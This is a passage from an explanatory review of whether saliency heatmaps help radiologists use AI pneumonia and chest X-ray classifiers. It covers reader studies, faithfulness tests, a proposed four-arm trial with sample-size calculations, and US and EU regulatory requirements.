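The radiologists nevertheless found the videos more intuitive, and one said that they did "much better" than the gradient maps. A short report on the same experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives results for each finding and shows some signs of a real benefit. For lung masses, confidence rose by 0.25 when the prediction was correct and fell by 0.15 when it was false. The classifier sometimes misclassified an implanted port, a device for giving drugs, as a mass, and the video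 made the mistake obvious by showing the port shrink.

This experiment measured radiologists' confidence in the AI. It did not measure their satisfaction on a standard scale, how well they could predict the AI's answers, or how accurate their own diagnoses were. Both displays included a map, so the experiment can't show whether the video would work better alone.

### More trust, little evidence on safety

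The same imbalance between opinion and performance appears across medical imaging. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies that they counted as clinician evaluations of AI explanations. The table covers only studies that measured an outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies reporting a benefit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
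| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 |

Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it, but this is an improvement only if clinicians don't also trust the AI when it is wrong. Only 11 of the 51 studies considered safety, for example whether explanations made clinicians accept wrong predictions. Of the six that tested it directly, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

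The review included brain scans, eye scans and photographs of skin as well as radiographs, and combined opinion surveys with diagnostic experiments. The median study had only ten evaluators, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Counting positive studies therefore can't show how large a benefit is, or whether it applies to pneumonia.

The count for diagnostic decisions also combines the effect of the AI with the effect of its explanation. For example, the review lists the study of neurosurgeons reading brain scans among the positive results, although most of their improvement came from the AI's prediction rather than the saliency map.

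Ud Din and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals and similar past cases look more promising than heatmaps. But they call the GANterfactual experiment their strongest evidence for this, and its 118 participants, whom they count as clinicians in their totals, were not experts, as they acknowledge elsewhere. They also report that counterfactuals scored significantly higher on trust than both kinds of heatmap, but the difference was significant only for LRP.

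Other studies in the review give more direct reasons to distrust clinicians' opinions of explanations. In one, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood the AI's output. In another, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

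## How should heatmaps be tested before readers rely on them?

A heatmap can pass one test and fail another, so the tests should match how readers will use the map. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps passed the randomization test but marked findings much less accurately than radiologists did. Using the maps alongside the model's confidence also barely improved the detection of its errors. A manufacturer could have published only the randomization result and called the maps validated.

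### Which test supports which claim

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The map reflects what the model computed | Whether the model used signs of disease |
| Overlap with expert outlines | The map marks the abnormality | Whether the model used it, and whether it is pneumonia |
| Error detection compared with confidence | The map contains information about errors that the score lacks | Whether readers can see that information |
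| Controlled reader study | These readers do better with the map on these images | What happens with other readers, diseases and working conditions |
| Trial in practice | Showing the map improves care at these hospitals | Why it does, and whether it will elsewhere |

Faithfulness tests change the model or the image and check whether the heatmap is consistent with the result. One common test hides the hottest patches of the image and measures how far the model's score falls. CAM is guaranteed to pass a version of this test that erases the network's features instead of image patches. In a network like CheXNet, the score z is the bias plus the average of the map's cells, so erasing the features in one cell lowers z by that cell's value divided by the number of cells. On a 7 × 7 grid, erasing a cell with a value of 49 lowers z by 1.

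Hiding the matching pixels gives a result that is harder to interpret. Each feature depends on a wider area of the radiograph than its own cell, and a chest with a grey square over one lung is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the image is strange, even if the hidden patch didn't matter. Researchers can partly check for this by hiding random patches as a comparison and by filling the gaps in several ways, such as with blurred tissue or a patch from a healthy patient.

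Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may show that a model used the wrong evidence. In the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the heatmaps that highlighted bone seem to have been faithful, but clinicians still accepted an age detector's output as a pneumonia rating.

Overlap with experts' boxes is the right test for a map meant to direct the reader's eye. Researchers should at least compare the map with a picture that is the same for every patient, such as the average of all the experts' boxes. They should also report each finding separately, because results can vary widely. The hottest point of DenseNet-121's maps fell on 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the NIH but on only 5.3% of pleural thickenings (thickenings of the lung's lining) in Hanoi. High overlap doesn't show that a map explains the classifier, since Qiu's map marked disease about as well as the standard methods without using the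 classifier.

If doctors are going to use the heatmap as a warning, it has to give information about the model's errors that the model's confidence score doesn't already provide. To test this, researchers should build an error detector that uses both the map and the score, fit it at one hospital and test it at another, because the relation between map and error may reverse between hospitals. Success would not show that doctors could see the warning, since a computer can detect a difference of 0.1 in enrichment that nobody would notice by eye. If the detector fails, that result applies only to the map statistic the researchers tested.

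### A pneumonia study that isolates the heatmap

A study of pneumonia could isolate the heatmap by giving radiologists the same radiographs and short clinical histories in four arms.

| Arm | What the radiologist also sees | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Nothing | Measures how hard each image is without advice |
| AI-only | The AI's score | Measures the effect of the answer |
| AI-plus-heatmap | The score and the model's map | Measures what the map adds |
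| AI-plus-uninformative-map | The score and another patient's map | Measures what any patch of colour adds |

The borrowed map in the last arm should come from a patient with a similar score, and the researchers should shift it to fit the new chest. It then has the expected colours and usually lies over the lungs, so readers can't dismiss it at a glance. Without this arm, researchers couldn't tell whether a gain in accuracy came from the location the map highlights or from a colourful display that makes readers look again or trust the AI more.

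| Accuracy compared with AI-only reading | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Better with the real map, unchanged with the borrowed one | Readers learn something from where the colour lies |
| With both maps, better on right advice and worse on wrong advice | Any colour makes readers more willing to agree |
| Unchanged with the real map, worse with the borrowed one | Readers follow the location, but the right location adds little |

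Suppose the study has 240 radiographs in four sets of 60. Each radiologist reads every image only once, so memory can't affect the result. They read a different set in each arm, and the sets rotate across four groups of radiologists so that every image appears in every arm. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* took about 40 seconds per case, and at that speed each radiologist would need less than three hours.

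Radiologists who rotate through the conditions may distrust the real maps if they have just worked with borrowed ones. Kayser and colleagues faced a similar problem. They randomized the order of the conditions, presented each as a different AI model, and enforced three-minute breaks between them. They also doubled the pay of the best-scoring 20% to keep people attentive. A pneumonia study could do the same, then check its result using only each radiologist's first set, which earlier conditions can't have influenced. The researchers would have to explain the borrowed maps to participants afterwards.

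The AI should be wrong on about 80 of the 240 images. A reasonable mix would be 30 false alarms from conditions that resemble pneumonia, 30 errors from shortcuts and 20 missed pneumonias. The AI would then be right on 67% of the images, close to the 70% that Kayser and colleagues chose so that their model would not seem too unreliable.

Researchers testing how one product's heatmaps affect readers should choose the images without looking at the maps, so that the mix of good and poor maps reflects what the product would produce. Kayser and colleagues had radiologists rate 160 examples and then picked 80 with an even spread of explanation quality, which suited their question about good and poor explanations. A product study should also show a map when the AI reports no pneumonia. Otherwise, readers in the AI-only and AI-plus-heatmap arms would see the same thing whenever the AI missed a pneumonia.

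The researchers could produce shortcut errors by training the model on radiographs from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, as Zech and colleagues did. An error should count as a shortcut error only if changing the suspected feature, without altering the lungs, reverses the model's answer. The set of errors should include some caused by localized features, such as side markers, and some caused by diffuse ones, such as exposure.

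The correct diagnosis should come from a panel of experts who have a CT scan taken within a few hours of the radiograph, the laboratory results and the later course of the illness, and who haven't seen the AI's output. A single radiology report isn't reliable enough. When Chapagai and colleagues tested DenseNet-121 on radiographs from Hanoi instead of the NIH, its average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. The rise is consistent with the cleaner labels in Hanoi, where five radiologists had agreed on each one.

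Poor labels could also hide part of a benefit. Suppose the heatmap helps readers accept right advice and reject wrong advice, raising their accuracy by 7 points on each. If 15% of the advice labeled wrong is actually right because the reference diagnosis is mistaken, readers who accept that advice more often will seem less accurate. The measured gain on wrong advice then shrinks to 0.85 × 7 − 0.15 × 7 = 4.9 points. Requiring CT also has a drawback, because patients who get a scan are often sicker or harder to diagnose than those who don't.

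For each image, the radiologists would say whether the patient has pneumonia and rate the likelihood from 0 to 100. The main result, fixed in advance, would be the difference in accuracy between reading with the AI's advice plus a heatmap and reading with the advice alone, when that advice is wrong. The researchers would report results separately for correct advice and for shortcut errors. A hospital could then weight the results by how often the AI is right on its own patients, which is probably more than 67% of the time.

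### Allowing for readers and images

Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis accounts for the fact that two readings tend to be similar if they are by the same radiologist or of the same difficult image. It treats the readers as a sample of all radiologists who might use the software, and the images as a sample of all patients they might see.

Let D be the average difference in accuracy between two arms. In the rotated design, its variance is roughly

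Var(D) = V_R/R + V_I/I + 2p(1 − p)/N

Here R is the number of readers, I is the number of images, and N is the number of readings in each arm. V_R and V_I measure how much the heatmap's effect varies between readers and between images, respectively, and p is the typical accuracy. The last term is the chance variation that would remain if every reading were independent. Ignoring the first two terms makes the result look more precise than it is.

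Recruiting more readers reduces some of the error in the estimated effect of the heatmap, but not the part that comes from variation between images. Suppose the effect varies between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the study has only ten images with wrong advice. The images alone contribute a standard error of 20/√10 = 6.3 points, so the 95% interval can't be narrower than about ±12 points, even with a thousand radiologists.

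### Why small studies miss harm

Many reader studies would be too small to detect harm from wrong advice. Take 100 images, an AI that is right on 90 of them, and ten readers in each arm. Only ten images have wrong advice, which gives 100 such readings per arm. If readers get about half of these right, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.071

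Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points. If the heatmap really lowered accuracy on wrong advice by 7 points, the study would show a statistically significant drop only about one time in six.

That calculation treats every reading as independent. If readings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval widens to ±19 points.

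The same study would have 900 readings per arm in which the AI's advice was right. With accuracy near 80%, the confidence interval for those readings would be about ±4 percentage points before accounting for clustering. The researchers could therefore find a significant benefit when the AI is right and "no significant harm" when it is wrong, even if the two effects were equally large.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point drop in accuracy, each arm needs about 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.07² = 800 readings in which the advice is wrong, again before adjusting for clustering. The next table compares three designs near 50% accuracy.

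| Design | Images with wrong advice | Readers | Readings of wrong advice per arm | 95% interval before clustering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The small study above | 10 | 10 per arm | 100 | ±14 points |
| Kayser and colleagues | 24 | 85, each in all four arms | about 510 | ±6 points |
| The proposed pneumonia study | 80 | 72, each in all four arms | 1,440 | ±4 points |

The proposed study has more than 800 readings per arm because it must allow for clustering. Suppose the heatmap's effect varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between readers and 10 points between images. In squared percentage points, the variance is then

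10²/72 + 10²/80 + 2 × 50²/1,440 = 1.39 + 1.25 + 3.47 = 6.11

The standard error is 2.5 points and the interval about ±5. The chance of detecting a 7-point harm is about 81%.

Those two standard deviations are guesses, and if the true values are larger, the study would need more images and readers. A pilot study could replace the guesses with estimates. Kayser and colleagues set their sample size with a simulation based on several pilot studies. Even with 72 radiologists, each arm would have only 540 readings of shortcut errors, giving a margin of error of ±6 percentage points for the difference between arms, before accounting for clustering. The study could therefore detect a large effect on those errors but not a small one.

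### Testing in a working hospital

To test whether heatmaps improve patients' treatment, which a reader study can't show, a hospital could show the AI's score for every patient and have the software turn on the heatmap for a random half of shifts. The researchers would count patients given antibiotics without having pneumonia, missed pneumonias, and extra CT scans. Such trials are scarce. Ud Din and colleagues found only one real-time deployment among their 51 studies, the San Diego survey, and it had no comparison group.

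The trial would have to be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had pneumonia, the San Diego network produced about 260 false alarms and nine misses. At that rate, each arm would need about 3,000 patients to yield 800 cases of wrong advice, and more after allowing for clustering by doctor. A drop in unnecessary antibiotics would be good evidence for showing the map at that hospital. It wouldn't show whether doctors had used the location of the colour or had become more cautious, and the result might not hold after a software update.

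Hospitals therefore need to keep checking after the trial ends. Heatmaps might help a little, because their statistics can change when patients or equipment change, and hospitals can detect this without labeling any images. For five of the six findings that Chapagai and colleagues could compare, DenseNet-121's maps were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH. But the vision transformer's maps were more concentrated at Stanford overall, and in Hanoi they were more concentrated for some findings and less for others. A change in the maps is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become less reliable.

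At Stanford, DenseNet-121's sensitivity for an enlarged heart was 13.6%, compared with 40.9% at the NIH, although the model still ranked patients well. A hospital could detect such low sensitivity by testing the model on a few hundred labelled radiographs of its own, and could correct much of it by changing the threshold.

### Should validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations can't reassure a doctor about an individual patient. A heatmap shows which part of the image the model used, but not which feature in that part. The doctor has to guess the feature, and she will tend to assume it was the one she would have looked for. The explanation may also be wrong, and she has no way to check it for that patient.

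Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that thorough testing, both at the hospital that built the model and at others, is a more direct route to safety than explanations, and they caution against requiring explanations for clinical use. Doctors already prescribe some drugs that researchers only partly understand, such as paracetamol, because trials have shown what they do. Ghassemi and colleagues still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many patients.

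*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in *Science* in 2021, similarly cautions against regulations that require explanations for AI models people can't interpret. Many AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved used such models, and explaining them means adding a second method that produces an explanation after the fact.

Later evidence mostly supports Ghassemi and colleagues on individual patients, since maps for false positives looked about as plausible as maps for correct findings.

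Validation can show that a model is right 90% of the time, but not which patients it gets wrong, so a doctor still needs information about the case in front of her. A heatmap doesn't necessarily provide it. The model's confidence is also specific to the patient, and it separated right findings from wrong ones better than the heatmaps did.

Another objection is that good results at one hospital may not hold at the next, as DenseNet-121's missed enlarged hearts show. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, explanations didn't offer protection where nobody had tested the model yet, and testing it locally was the better remedy.

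Patients depend on the doctor and the software together, so a slightly less accurate AI that is easier to understand could lead to better care if doctors use it more wisely. A heatmap could likewise help without being a trustworthy explanation. In Senoner and colleagues' study, radiologists raised fewer false alarms with Grad-CAM maps, even though they could not have known whether the maps were faithful to the model.

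This reply refutes the argument that heatmaps should be removed from software because they explain poorly. But it relies on the kind of evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues ask for, since only a test with readers can show that the doctor and the software do better together. A narrower part of their argument, that a plausible heatmap is not a reason to believe the software's answer in a particular case, still holds and is well supported.

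There is also a moral case for explanations. A patient who received the wrong treatment may want to know why, and a doctor may need to justify following the software. A heatmap helps little with either, because it shows which part of the lung the model responded to but not why. The doctor's account of the evidence, together with records of how the model performed on similar patients, would be a better explanation.

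### What US rules require

The US rule for software that marks parts of a medical image fits Ghassemi and colleagues' view fairly well. It requires manufacturers to provide evidence that readers perform better with the software, and to describe in the labelling situations where it may fail. It doesn't require them to explain individual answers.

A 2016 US statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so adding a heatmap can't exempt a pneumonia detector from FDA regulation.

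The FDA also publishes recommendations that manufacturers don't have to follow. Guiding principles it issued with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021 emphasise how well the human and AI perform as a team, including whether people can interpret the output. Principles from 2024 recommend telling users about the logic behind an output "when available", but neither document prescribes heatmaps.

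### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further on human oversight. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. Most software that helps diagnose pneumonia falls into this class. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

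Heatmaps are one possible way to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require them. A heatmap that made doctors more likely to accept wrong answers would work against Article 14, however transparent it looked. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them, but that right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, not medical devices as such.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, so none applies yet. Products already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit particular duties where the law on a type of product already gives equal protection.

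The European Union already requires providers and organisations using AI to take measures that help their staff learn about it. This duty is weaker than the one in the original Act, which required them to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. For a hospital, the measures could include teaching doctors that heatmap colour on a collarbone may mean the model relied on a shortcut, though the law doesn't specify such training.

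The high-risk duties may change again before 2028. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for each sector, but the Council succeeded in keeping medical devices under both sets of rules. A separate reform of the medical device regulations could reverse that. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Commission's proposal would exempt medical devices from the high-risk requirements unless a further legal act applied specific ones to them.

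*EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in Pharmazeutische Zeitung reports that the Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. According to the Council of the EU, the full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

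### What reporting guidelines ask for

Of the guidelines on what researchers should report in a paper, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) comes closest to requiring a test of heatmaps. Under its 2020 version, researchers should describe any method of explanation, such as saliency maps, and how they validated it. The checklist doesn't specify which test they should use.

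CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for randomized trials, recommends reporting how the AI's output contributed to decisions and analyzing its errors. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies, recommends reporting how often users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. Both would help a reader judge over-reliance, but neither calls for a study arm that shows the AI's answer without its explanation. An author could satisfy the CLAIM checklist with an overlap score alone, even if no doctor had ever used the map.
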